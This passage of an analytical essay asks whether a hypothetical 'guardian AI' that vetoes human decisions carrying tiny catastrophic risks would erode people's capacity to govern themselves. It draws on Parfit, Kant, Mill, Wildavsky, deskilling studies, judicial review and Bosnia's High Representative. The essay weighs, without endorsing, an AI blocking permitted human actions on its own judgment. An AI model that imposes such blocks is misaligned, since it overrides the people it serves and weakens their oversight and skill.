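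The case closest to a guardian's is what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days. A torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn makes an imperceptible difference to his victim's pain, but by the end the pain is severe. There are a thousand such torturers, but each has his own victim, so none can blame the others. Unlike the torturer, the guardian means well, which matters a great deal for blame. But small harms add up whatever the motive, so after a thousand blocks a guardian could not defend the result by pointing out how little the last one did.

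The same chapter also supports the guardian's caution. Parfit criticises people who ignore very small chances when the stakes are high or the chance recurs many times. Suppose each of the many parts in a nuclear reactor has a one in a million chance, every day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If engineers treated that chance as zero, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. The guardian's low threshold for blocking depends on this kind of reasoning. Its defenders would be inconsistent if they multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous loss but treated a tiny loss of practice as zero, however many times the guardian imposed it.

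The most serious challenge to using Parfit against the guardian comes from Parfit himself. In *Reasons and Persons* he had said that it is sometimes necessary to judge acts by what a whole set of them does. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, withdrew this claim: "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He now thought it was enough to consider the effects of single acts, provided people counted them properly. While the water cart has room, every pint has the same effect, so one more pint has the average effect. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow. In other cases the effect of each further act may shrink gradually. Parfit says that when the effect of one more act differs from the average, people should go by the former. He says so only in the outline of a section missing from the draft, so he may never have fully worked out the argument. But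 the rule gives the right answer in the illustration with *kn*², where the 75th block adds 149*k* to the total although the average is 75*k*.

A defender of per-decision reasoning can accept Parfit's later view that small losses matter and tell the guardian to count them in each decision. The water and torture cases also do not show that losses grow, because each pint and each turn of the switch does as much as the one before. The objector needs independent evidence that the losses compound.

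In the 1988 draft, Parfit describes one kind of case, taken from the philosopher Donald Regan, that people cannot solve by accurately weighing the effects of each single act. Two people each choose between A and B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both are doing A, either would make things worse by switching alone. Parfit compares this to standing on the lower of two peaks, where every step leads downhill even though there is higher ground elsewhere.

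After years of blocking, a guardian could be on a lower peak of this sort. If it lifted one block, out-of-practice officials might handle that decision badly and have few others to learn from. If it lifted many blocks for several years, they might recover their skill and everyone might be better off. Judged one at a time, though, each block should stay. Parfit compares people who act separately to rooks in chess, which move only along a row or column, and says they can move diagonally, like queens, only if they act together. The guardian controls all its blocks, so it could make the diagonal move by itself, but it would have to work out the effects of lifting many blocks at once to discover that the move was worth making.

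## What people lose when they are kept from making mistakes

To measure how much practice people lose, we first need to know what they practise when they govern themselves. In the mosquito example, the ministry, the biosafety agency and the villages have to notice a problem and a possible remedy, deliberate, commit to a plan, act, see the result, answer for it, and revise the plan. Real decisions move back and forth between these seven steps, but it is useful to separate them because a veto removes some immediately and affects others only after years.

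### What one block removes

| Step | In the mosquito release | After one block | Once people expect blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Doctors and ecologists see a problem and a possible remedy | Still happens | Fades, because looking rarely leads to anything |
| Deliberating | Three years of argument | Still happens | Gets shorter, or turns into guessing what the guardian will allow |
| Committing | The ministry approves the release | Happens, but nothing follows | People approve plans carelessly or stop proposing them |
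| Acting | The team releases the insects | Gone | Gone |
| Seeing the result | Ecologists count mosquitoes, doctors count malaria cases | Gone | Gone |
| Answering for it | The minister defends the outcome | Gone, except for defending the plan | Gone |
| Revising | The next release corrects the faults of the last | People can revise only to satisfy the guardian | Mostly gone |

The guardian blocks a decision after people have committed to it but before they act, so they still do all the arguing, which is much of politics. But if it blocks the release of an organism, for example, nobody finds out who argued well. An ecologist who exaggerated the danger and one who played it down end up with the same reputation, and both will advise the ministry next time.

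The officials do learn something from being stopped. If they redesign the gene drive to die out after a few generations and the guardian allows it, they have become better at predicting the guardian, much as lawyers learn to predict judges. This skill would be of little use if the guardian ever failed or left, and it teaches the officials hardly anything about mosquitoes.

A single veto probably deprives people of only a little learning. The results of public decisions arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else, and a ministry can also learn by watching what happens in other countries. But it would have no foreign examples to learn from if the guardian blocked the same kind of action everywhere, as it would if the risk were the same everywhere.

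### When a proposal is no longer worth the trouble

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), explained why the earlier steps would fade too. He thought hardly anyone takes the trouble to think when it is "to have no outward effect", or trains for a post he has no chance of holding. Mill added that "the certainty of its impotence" restrains effort even more than active discouragement does.

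A guardian's blocks would seldom be certain, however, and people will attempt something that is likely to fail if the reward is large enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is worth 100 to the ministry and a proposal costs 10 to prepare. Submitting a proposal is worthwhile as long as the guardian blocks fewer than nine in ten. An extra year of fieldwork costs another 10 and would add 15 to the value of the release. The ministry gets that 15 only if the release goes ahead, so the fieldwork is worthwhile only if the guardian blocks fewer than one in three. If the guardian blocked half of all releases, the ministry would keep submitting proposals but would prepare them less thoroughly, without the extra year of fieldwork.

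If fieldwork made a block less likely, the guardian would give the ministry a reason to take more care, as a strict examiner does. Fieldwork will often have this effect when the risks are ordinary. It is less likely to when the guardian acts on a risk of one in 100,000, because a year in the field rarely produces enough evidence to lower that estimate below one in a million.

Discouragement of this kind gives the objector a reason to think that losses compound. An early block deprives the ministry of practice in the last four steps of one decision. If a later block convinces the officials that proposals are no longer worth making, they lose practice in all seven steps of the decisions they never attempt. But the loss from each block cannot keep rising as it does in the *kn*² illustration. It would climb for a while and then fall close to zero, because once the officials have given up, another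 block takes almost nothing more from them. A guardian that examined only its latest block at that stage would find it harmless, and would have few blocks to examine because the officials would rarely propose anything.

How much people lose depends on how far the discouragement spreads. Mill conceded that even under an absolute ruler people run their own households and businesses, which preserves some practical ability "within a certain narrow range of ideas". Officials who have given up on gene drives can still run hospitals. If they came to expect vetoes there too, they would have few decisions left to practise on.

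### Learning to walk by falling

The oldest of the classical arguments, Immanuel Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. Kant thinks most people stay immature because it is comfortable and because those he calls their guardians encourage it. The guardians keep them harnessed to a go-cart, the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk, and warn them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Kant replies that the danger "is not actually so great", since people would learn to walk after a few falls. But he grants that someone who has never been allowed to try really is incapable for the time being, and would be unsure about jumping even the smallest ditch if he threw off the harness.

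Kant's argument is close to the objector's account of the blocked ministry, but a guardian AI exists because some mistakes are fatal. Its defenders can say that Kant assumed people would survive their mistakes, which is the point in dispute. In the earlier example, however, civilisation would have recovered from 99,999 of the 100,000 blocked actions. Kant's point applies to all of these, although nobody can identify the one action to which it doesn't apply.

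A defender of the guardian can find more support in the rest of Kant's essay. Kant thought enlightenment required only the freedom to reason in public, as a writer addressing the whole reading world, and not the freedom to act. An officer must obey an order he thinks mistaken but may publish his criticism afterwards, and a citizen must pay a tax but may then argue that it is unjust. Kant admires the ruler who tells his subjects to argue as much as they like, "but obey!", and he even suggests that a little less civil freedom gives people's minds more room to develop. A guardian that stopped actions but never silenced anyone would meet this standard. It would leave noticing and deliberating untouched, the steps Kant cared about most.

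His main example, however, was religion, where much of the activity is thinking and arguing. A congregation can reform its creed by discussion, but villagers cannot find out that way whether a mosquito population will collapse.

Kant also objected much more strongly to permanent guardians than to temporary ones. He held that if an assembly of clergy bound itself and its successors for ever to an unchangeable creed, the contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it, because one age may not prevent the next from correcting its errors. He would accept a provisional arrangement for a short, definite time, provided that everybody could criticise it in print. A permanent guardian AI fails this test because it has no end date, and the 200-year term of Goertzel's AI Nanny is hardly short.

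### Kind rulers in Tocqueville and Mill

In *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a kind of oppression he could not name. He imagined a power above all citizens that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would be like a parent's authority, except that it would keep people in perpetual childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would seldom force people to act but would constantly restrain them from acting, until they lost the habit of using their own will. He thought voting every few years would not save them, because people who had given up governing themselves would also choose their rulers badly.

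Tocqueville's description fits a veto well, but he thought that many small restraints did more damage than a few large ones. He argued that obedience on rare, important occasions reminds people of their servitude only now and then and burdens only a few of them, whereas subjection in minor affairs "crosses them at every turn" until they surrender. If he was right, a guardian that stopped only gene drives, new weapons and risky physics experiments would leave most people's characters unchanged, even if it affected a few ministries and laboratories. The objector then has to show that the vetoes would also reach ordinary activities. With a threshold of one in a million they might, because many routine laboratory experiments, software releases and imports of live animals could carry a suspected risk of that size.

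Tocqueville was making a prediction, and he gave no example of a people already weakened by such a power. Mill did try to argue from experience. He was attacking the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good. For the sake of argument, he granted that the monarch would rule well, but he pointed out that this would require an all-seeing ruler with correct and detailed knowledge of every branch of government in every district. Mill thought no human could manage this. A superintelligence might, so his imaginary case is more relevant now than it was in 1861.

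John Stuart Mill wrote that even under a good despot, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Most people would know about public business only as dilettantes, much as people who have never handled a tool know about the mechanical arts. They would also stop caring about it, because people care about their country when they have something to do for it. Mill concluded that in any fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, since a bad one at least leaves people with the spirit to rebel. He thought the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for the cruelty of Tiberius.

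A guardian AI, however, would only stop some of the things people decided to do, not manage all their affairs. Mill considered a ruler closer to this, who keeps absolute power in reserve but allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. He accepted that this would remove "a considerable part of the evils" of despotism, since people would again develop political ability. But they would also develop opinions, and sooner or later a majority would oppose the ruler. He would then have to give way and stop being a despot, or face a lasting conflict that he was bound to lose. A guardian could avoid most such conflicts by giving way on everything except suspected catastrophes. It would not lose the remaining conflicts, so people would have to live with them or drop the issue.

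Mill's evidence that public duties improve people is thin. He credits the popular courts and assembly of Athens with raising the average citizen's intellect above that of any other people, and he thinks jury service and parish office must have widened the minds of lower-middle-class Englishmen. He does not compare jurors with similar people who never served. In the same chapter, he attributes the fortunes of whole nations to the supposed passivity and envy of "Orientals" and southern Europeans, a prejudice that gives his claim no support.

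If the jury example is sound, it partly supports the case for a guardian. Jurors serve rarely and briefly, yet Mill believed that serving made a marked difference to them. People might therefore keep much of their civic ability by making a modest number of decisions, as long as those decisions took effect.

### Trial without error

Kant and Mill were concerned with what guardianship does to people's minds and characters. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that too much protection also makes a society less safe. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his contrast between two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". The second approach allows nothing until someone guarantees that it will do no harm. Wildavsky called this anticipation, meaning control by a central mind that predicts and prevents dangers. He preferred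 resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear, and thought modern societies had invested too little in it.

He argued that nobody can tell in advance which imagined dangers are real, and that guarding against the wrong ones uses up resources. He also argued that wealth protects people against dangers of every kind, including unforeseen ones, and that societies become wealthy by trying things. Avoiding trials prevents new errors, he said, but it also reduces new learning. The website Contemporary Thinkers adds that if a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for many years, they may replace it with one they know much less about. Likewise, blocking the mosquito release could lead the ministry to spray more insecticide.

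A superintelligence would weaken some of these reasons. It could forecast dangers better than any agency Wildavsky had in mind, it could check the substitutes, and it might make everyone rich. The argument about learning would remain, because people would not gain experience themselves just by having an experienced guardian.

Wildavsky supported that argument with an analogy to the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who had found that populations in harsh, changeable climates became good at surviving extremes, while those in mild, stable ones kept steadier numbers but coped worse with a sudden shock. The analogy offers limited reassurance, because harsh conditions may leave hardy populations behind partly by eliminating the others, and a guardian exists to prevent such losses.

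Existential risk limits Wildavsky's claim because, as Bostrom pointed out, people can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Wildavsky had recognised this problem ten years before his 1988 book. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation in which "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe", so that people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's summary of the 1988 book, he accepted the prevention of large-scale harm in some cases and held only that resilience is usually better. A defender of the guardian can agree with all of this and say that the guardian handles the exceptions.

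Wildavsky's argument can still justify counting some of the harm from blocking as a risk of catastrophe. He held that safety decays unless people continually renew it. If the guardian broke down or overlooked a danger, as American scientists overlooked the second form of lithium before Castle Bravo, people who had not handled a serious emergency for a century would have to handle that one. If their inexperience made civilisation even slightly more likely to end, the guardian would have to multiply that increase by the same enormous loss that it uses to justify its blocks. An added risk of one in a million, spread over all the blocks that caused it, would count only slightly against each, but an added risk of one in a hundred would cancel the whole benefit of blocking a thousand actions that each carried a risk of one in 100,000.

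### Two dangers of help

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) gives another account of how protection weakens people. He says people live by their own strength when they steer their own futures and can grasp some of the relation between their actions and the consequences. In his view, help from something much stronger can spoil this in two ways. The help may be so strong that the result no longer depends on people's choices, or they may believe the help is so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength.

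Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with an AI that wants someone to make at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. On one view she earned 99.975 per cent of the money, but on another she earned none of it in any meaningful sense, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given her the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her a million outright and leaves her to earn $999,750 on top. The second AI gives far more help but interferes less, because every dollar she earns adds to the total she ends up with.

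A guardian that could identify catastrophes perfectly would resemble the generous AI, because it would guarantee people a future and let them decide everything else about it. But when a guardian blocks something it mistakes for a catastrophe, it also decides a matter that never threatened anyone's survival. If the guardian was always going to stop the mosquito release, the number of malaria cases in those villages did not depend on what the villagers decided.

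The second danger comes from people's belief that the guardian will protect them, so it can arise before the guardian has blocked anything. An ecologist who trusts the guardian to catch any fatal flaw has less reason to spend a year looking for one. The guardian could pretend to be less reliable than it is, but Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He suggests instead a world with better rules that are stable enough for people to learn and use.

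His evidence is slight. He says some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, and gives the example of a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, but he adds that the outcome also depends on genes and that not every overhelped child suffers. The argument does at least separate a loss of control from a loss of motivation. A guardian that worked in secret would not make anyone relax, but people would still lose control over the results.

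In *Government Regulation of Irrationality* (2006), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Gregory Mitchell replied to scholars who wanted the law to protect people from their own errors of reasoning. They said these scholars treated competence as fixed and asked only whether a rule would improve the next choice. Competence depends partly on experience, they argued, and people who expect protection have less reason to acquire it. A rule could therefore improve every choice it governs and still make people worse at choosing. Klick and Mitchell called this effect a cognitive hazard, by analogy with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care.

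The objector makes the same complaint about per-decision reasoning. Klick and Mitchell based theirs on economics and existing psychological research, not on their own experiment. They had in mind errors that people would otherwise have learned from, but nobody learns to avoid extinction by experience. People also took little care over chances of one in 100,000 before there was a guardian, so they may have little care to lose. The cognitive hazard is more serious where a guardian's blocks also prevent ordinary failures, such as a release that doesn't work.

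### Doctors and overseers who rely on AI

No experiment has studied people whose decisions a superior intelligence could veto. The most recent evidence is about people who get help from machines, and it applies to a guardian AI only indirectly, because these people still carry out their own decisions.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). They looked only at examinations done without the system, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of about a fifth.

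The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients examined without AI. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect would last. If the AI did cause the fall, these experienced doctors seem to have become worse at noticing, the step that a single block leaves intact, even though they went on examining patients, acting on what they saw and answering for it.

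*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Supervisors have to approve one request after another and soon stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct once it has passed its tests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

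Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. They draw on studies of automation, programmers' reports about themselves, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a chatbot. A difference in brain activity during a task does not by itself show a lasting loss of skill. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is stronger against the comparison with search engines than against the general claim that people will adapt, since people have had only a few years to do so.

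In the paper's cases, the AI proposes and the human holds the veto, but under a guardian AI these roles are reversed. The supervisors lose their skill because the system rarely needs them to step in, while the officials in the mosquito example would lose theirs because their plans are never carried out. The paper would apply more directly to a human board that reviewed the guardian's vetoes. If nearly all of them looked justified, the board would soon approve them without much thought.

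### Experiments on error and control

Psychologists have come close to testing the effect of preventing mistakes by comparing two ways of teaching a skill. In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance and are told to expect errors and learn from them. In the usual alternative, they follow step-by-step instructions that keep them from going wrong. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Learners given error management training did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, which puts the average member of their group ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group.

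The advantage was 0.20 standard deviations on new tasks that resembled the training and 0.80 on tasks with a different structure. The larger figure puts the average learner ahead of nearly four-fifths of the comparison group. A guardian AI would be least certain about actions unlike anything people have done before, so it would block those most often. If the result carried over to self-government, people would lose the experience of error that best prepares them for unfamiliar problems.

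This evidence may not carry over to protective vetoes. Many of the studies taught people to use computer programs, the training was short, and the errors did no harm. The participants were acquiring a skill, whereas the objector worries about people losing one. The comparison group received instructions, which is closer to being helped, and nobody stopped them from carrying out their own plans.

The best-known research on powerlessness began in 1967, when Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that the dogs could end by pressing a panel. A second group received shocks of the same length but could not stop them, and a third received none. Later the researchers put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been powerless failed to escape, and many endured the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that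 these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They called this learned helplessness, and it seems to describe what would happen to the blocked officials.

Nearly fifty years later, the same two psychologists reversed their theory. *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (Maier and Seligman, 2016) reviews brain research, much of it on rats, and concludes that passivity is the unlearned response to long-lasting harm, and that animals instead learn that they have control. When they detect control, a region at the front of the brain suppresses the passive response, and past experience of control can lead them to expect it later.

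The revision partly weakens the objection to the guardian. If vetoes taught helplessness, each one would do damage, even to people who succeeded in most of what they tried. But if people have to learn that they can affect events, the danger is having too few successes, and occasional vetoes among many decisions that go ahead should do little harm. Young officials who had never carried out a large decision would be most at risk. All this is a long way from the experiments, which used repeated electric shocks, whereas officials overruled by a guardian can discuss the reasons.

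Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, studied everyday choices among 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, and let them each choose a plant to look after and decide which evening to see a film. Residents of the other floor heard that the staff were responsible for them. Nurses watered their plants, and the staff chose the film night. Three weeks later, ratings by the residents and nurses showed overall improvement in 93 per cent of the first group and decline in 71 per cent of the second. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

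Those figures made the study famous, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers assigned one whole floor to each treatment, so any other difference between the floors could have affected the results. They later published a correction that left the difference in deaths only marginally significant. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing and how much from an encouraging talk.

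Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment in which students visited 40 residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. A second group could not choose but knew in advance when a visitor would come, a third had visits at random, and a fourth had none. The residents who could choose or predict the visits did better at first. The visits stopped when the experiment ended. Schulz and Hanusa (1978), in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, followed the residents for up to 42 months and found that the two groups that had benefited declined sharply, while the other two stayed much the same.

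This may be the more relevant study for a guardian AI, which would take control from people who are used to having it. The residents who had random visits also lost their visitors but did not decline in the same way, so the loss of company alone does not explain the result. But the residents who could only predict the visits declined along with those who had chosen them, so losing predictability may have mattered as much as losing control. If so, a guardian might do less harm if people could foresee its vetoes, and officials could put their effort into plans that would go ahead. The study cannot settle this, because each group had only about ten elderly people and a student's visit is a much smaller matter than the government of a country.

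## Parliaments and a country under frequent veto

Elected bodies have long worked under outsiders who can overrule them. In many countries, courts strike down laws that conflict with the constitution, a power called judicial review. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, a foreign official has had the power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians since 1997. Critics of both arrangements complain that people who expect someone else to correct them become worse at governing.

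### Lawmakers who leave the constitution to the courts

The American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer wrote in 1893 that legislators felt little responsibility for keeping within the constitution because they assumed judges would correct them. In a 1901 book about Chief Justice John Marshall, he added that even a justified ruling against a law does some harm, because the correction comes from outside and the public misses the political education of fighting the question out and correcting its own mistake. He feared that frequent and easy recourse to the courts would reduce people's political capacity.

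Thayer's remedy was for judges to intervene rarely. Tushnet (1995), in *Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation*, quotes Thayer's rule that courts should overturn a law only if the legislators "have not merely made a mistake, but have made a very clear one". A guardian AI would follow nearly the opposite rule, since it would block actions over very small risks. Thayer could be lenient because a parliament can repeal a bad law.

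Tushnet separates two kinds of harm that judicial review may do. *Policy distortion* occurs when legislators choose a less effective policy over others the constitution also allows because it is easier to defend in court. *Democratic debilitation* occurs when legislators and voters stop working out what the constitution requires and leave the question to judges. In the mosquito example, a health ministry that sprayed insecticide because it expected no veto from the guardian would be an example of policy distortion. If its officials stopped assessing ecological risks at all, that would be debilitation. Only debilitation is a loss of practice, since a ministry that plans around the guardian may be working harder than before.

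Tushnet's discussion of distortion drew on a study of the French Constitutional Council, which could then examine a law only after parliament had passed it and before it took effect. A guardian would block laws at the same stage. Tushnet suggested that even minimal judicial review might not fully solve the problem. If he was right, a guardian could not prevent distortion just by blocking less often, because officials might still change their plans to avoid a rare veto. His discussion of debilitation turned to Canada, where legislatures can override some rulings. He found that this power had not kept democratic debate as vigorous as American admirers supposed. He concluded only that the two problems "may be serious enough" to bear out Thayer's concern.

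This evidence comes from case studies because nobody can observe the same parliament with and without a court, and it is hard to measure how carefully legislators think about a constitution. Examples of the attitude Thayer disliked are easier to find. When President George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002, he said that parts of it raised serious constitutional concerns and that he expected the courts to resolve them. The objector has to show that lawmakers who neglect a task for long enough become unable to do it. Examples like this one do not show that, because Bush saw the problem and chose to leave it to the courts.

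Some scholars think courts are too weak to do so much damage. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that American courts achieve little social change without help from elected politicians. By 1964, ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, only about one black child in a hundred in the South went to school with white children. Desegregation sped up after Congress and the executive branch acted. Politicians still have plenty to do when judges need them to enforce rulings, but a guardian AI would enforce its own vetoes.

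Others think courts improve debate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted judges to check whether legislators had deliberated or had just done what lobbyists asked. In Canada, *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures* (Hogg and Bushell, 1997) found that legislatures usually responded when a court struck down a law, most often by passing an amended one. In these cases the ruling gave legislators another round of practice, because a court gives reasons and often objects only to the means, so parliament can pursue the same goal another way. A guardian could sometimes leave room for another attempt too, but not if every version of a plan carried a risk above its threshold.

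Judicial review is also much rarer than the vetoes the objector has in mind. Since 1789 the US Supreme Court has struck down, on average, less than one Act of Congress a year. Even if American legislators have lost nothing at that rate, they might lose a great deal under a hundred vetoes a year.

### An envoy who could make law

Bosnia has come closer to that rate. The war of 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people and drove nearly half the population from their homes. The Dayton Agreement ended the war and divided the country into two largely self-governing parts, one for Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, called the Federation, and one for Serbs, called Republika Srpska. It set up a national presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, each of whom could block decisions. It also created the post of High Representative, held by a foreign diplomat who would help the parties carry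 out the settlement but at first could not impose anything.

After two years the country still had no common passport, currency or flag. Wartime leaders were back in power, and paramilitaries were stopping refugees from going home. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and international organisations that oversees the peace agreement, met in Bonn. It welcomed the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions "as he judges necessary", including temporary laws when the parties could not agree and measures against officials who broke the agreement. These became known as the Bonn powers.

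The High Representative soon imposed a citizenship law, a flag and a design for banknotes. In March 1998 he dismissed the Croat mayor of Stolac for obstructing the return of Bosniak refugees. The mayor resigned at once, and his party named a successor the next day. These early interventions dealt with specific obstacles to peace, and it is hard to argue that Bosnians would have governed themselves better if refugees had stayed in exile. The case for imposing the flag is less clear, because politicians who might eventually have compromised over it no longer had to.

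### How often the office intervened

*Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin, 2003), the best-known attack on the Bonn powers, compares Bosnia's overseers to the British rulers of India. Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin ran the European Stability Initiative, a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo. They counted 31 uses of the powers in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002, and put the rate under Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who took over in May 2002, at about 14 a month.

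The lawyer Bart Szewczyk made a separate count for EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, in *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010). He sorted 895 decisions from the records of the Office of the High Representative (OHR) into eight subject categories. The table gives his yearly totals and two of the categories.

| Year | High Representative | Decisions | Removals and suspensions | Decisions on people indicted for war crimes |
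|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Westendorp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1998 | Westendorp | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 1999 | Westendorp, Petritsch | 90 | 32 | 0 |
| 2000 | Petritsch | 86 | 28 | 0 |
| 2001 | Petritsch | 54 | 14 | 0 |
| 2002 | Petritsch, Ashdown | 153 | 21 | 0 |
| 2003 | Ashdown | 96 | 7 | 18 |
| 2004 | Ashdown | 158 | 6 | 85 |
| 2005 | Ashdown | 91 | 34 | 1 |
| 2006 | Ashdown, Schwarz-Schilling | 57 | 22 | 0 |
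| 2007 | Schwarz-Schilling, Lajčák | 37 | 3 | 1 |
| 2008 | Lajčák | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 2009 | Lajčák, Inzko | 31 | 9 | 2 |

The two counts match for 2001 and 2002 and differ by two for 1998, but they do not agree on the trend. Knaus and Martin wrote that each High Representative used the powers more often than the last, and that Wolfgang Petritsch tripled his predecessor's average of four decisions a month. Even if Petritsch had made every decision that Szewczyk recorded from 1999 to 2002, he would have averaged about 11 a month over his roughly 34 months in office. His actual average must have been lower, because Carlos Westendorp and Ashdown made some of those decisions. The number of decisions also fell by 40 per cent between 1999 and 2001. Ashdown did not sustain his rate of 14 a month either, and averaged fewer than ten over his three full years in office. Part of the difference may come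 from how each author counted. For example, the office dismissed 22 officials on one day in November 1999, which could count as one decision or 22.

The 2004 peak is also misleading, because more than half of that year's decisions concerned people indicted for war crimes. Without those decisions the total would be 73, less than half the 2002 total. The figures show that outsiders often overruled Bosnian institutions, in some periods about three times a week, but they do not show that each intervention led to more. The numbers fell after 2005 largely because the overseers decided to hold back, so they are a poor measure of how well Bosnians could govern themselves.

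### Why the grounds kept widening

The overseers also found a new reason why Bosnia still needed them each time they had dealt with one set of problems. At first they acted against specific threats to the peace. In 1997, before the Bonn meeting, international troops seized the transmitters of Bosnian Serb television to stop broadcasts that incited violence. By 2003, according to Knaus and Martin, the High Representative was using the word "emergency" for inefficient tax collection, excessive regulation of business and corruption in public utilities.

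In 1999 the office dismissed Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees of all groups to return. Croat extremists had badly beaten him the year before. The office praised his work for refugees but said the attack and continuing threats prevented him from doing his job. Knaus and Martin say he had annoyed international field officers by complaining about their slow progress. If they are right, the office used a power meant for removing people who obstructed the peace agreement to dismiss someone who was trying to carry it out.

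They used this power even more widely on the courts. In 2000 the office set up a system for investigating citizens' complaints about corrupt or biased judges and prosecutors. It led to only six dismissals nationwide, perhaps because few judges were corrupt, or because people were afraid to complain or could not prove anything. The office decided that the system had failed and made all judges and prosecutors reapply for their jobs, including those who had already passed a review and received life tenure. The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and the rule of law, objected that this punished people without evidence of misconduct. In May 2002 the office suspended ten judges, a prosecutor and a deputy minister on a single day, and after that hardly anyone in the justice system dared to criticise the reapplication plan.

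In the mosquito example, people went on arguing after a block, at least at first. In Bosnia, judges and ministers stopped arguing in public because they feared for their jobs. A guardian that blocked actions without ever dismissing anyone would not cause this fear, but it would put a similar burden of proof on anyone proposing an action. Bosnian judges had to prove they were fit for office, and the ministry would have to prove its mosquito release was almost certainly safe.

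Knaus and Martin blame the widening on motives found in any institution, such as avoiding blame and staying in existence, and on the lack of precise limits on the powers. An aligned guardian would not have those motives, and a numerical threshold is a precise limit. If the guardian kept the threshold fixed, it would not start blocking trivial things once it had dealt with the serious ones.

### Politicians who asked someone else to decide

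The High Representative had justified imposing laws by pointing out that nationalist parties would not pass them. In November 2000 a coalition of less nationalist parties, the Alliance for Change, won the general election with strong international support, so this reason no longer seemed to apply. But the day after the election, the High Representative's office imposed ten laws on subjects from the courts to weights and measures. It also gave the incoming politicians lists of more laws to pass within a hundred days.

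Key parties in the Alliance wanted the Office of the High Representative (OHR) to keep intervening. Knaus and Martin report that these parties agreed to form a government only if the High Representative took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One party, led by Haris Silajdžić, insisted in writing that the High Representative should punish anyone who obstructed change. An OHR official complained that local parties were now trying to use the office against their opponents.

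Some Bosnians outside politics wanted even more intervention. In January 2000 four intellectuals in Sarajevo asked Petritsch to suspend parliament and the presidency and run the country as a protectorate for a year. He refused, replying that people would learn to run their country only by doing it, and that even his limited powers had created a certain culture of dependency. But he promised to keep imposing necessary laws if parliament failed to pass them. In December 2002 Ashdown similarly told newly elected members of parliament, "The less you reform, the more I will have to."

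Ashdown meant this as pressure, but the politicians also learned from it that they would get a reform even if they did nothing. Suppose a party wants a law that will cost it votes. If the High Representative imposes the law, the party gets the reform and can blame a foreigner for it. Even politicians who are able to govern then have good reason to refuse to vote for the law. The Alliance's behaviour is good evidence that the powers made parties less willing to take responsibility, but much weaker evidence that the powers made them less able to. Not all of the Alliance's leaders accepted the arrangement. In October 2001 Zlatko Lagumdžija, who headed the Bosnian government, protested that domestic authorities were taking the blame for the failures of international organisations. He asked for clear criteria for when Bosnia would count as a normal country, but nobody acted on his request.

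### Holding the powers back

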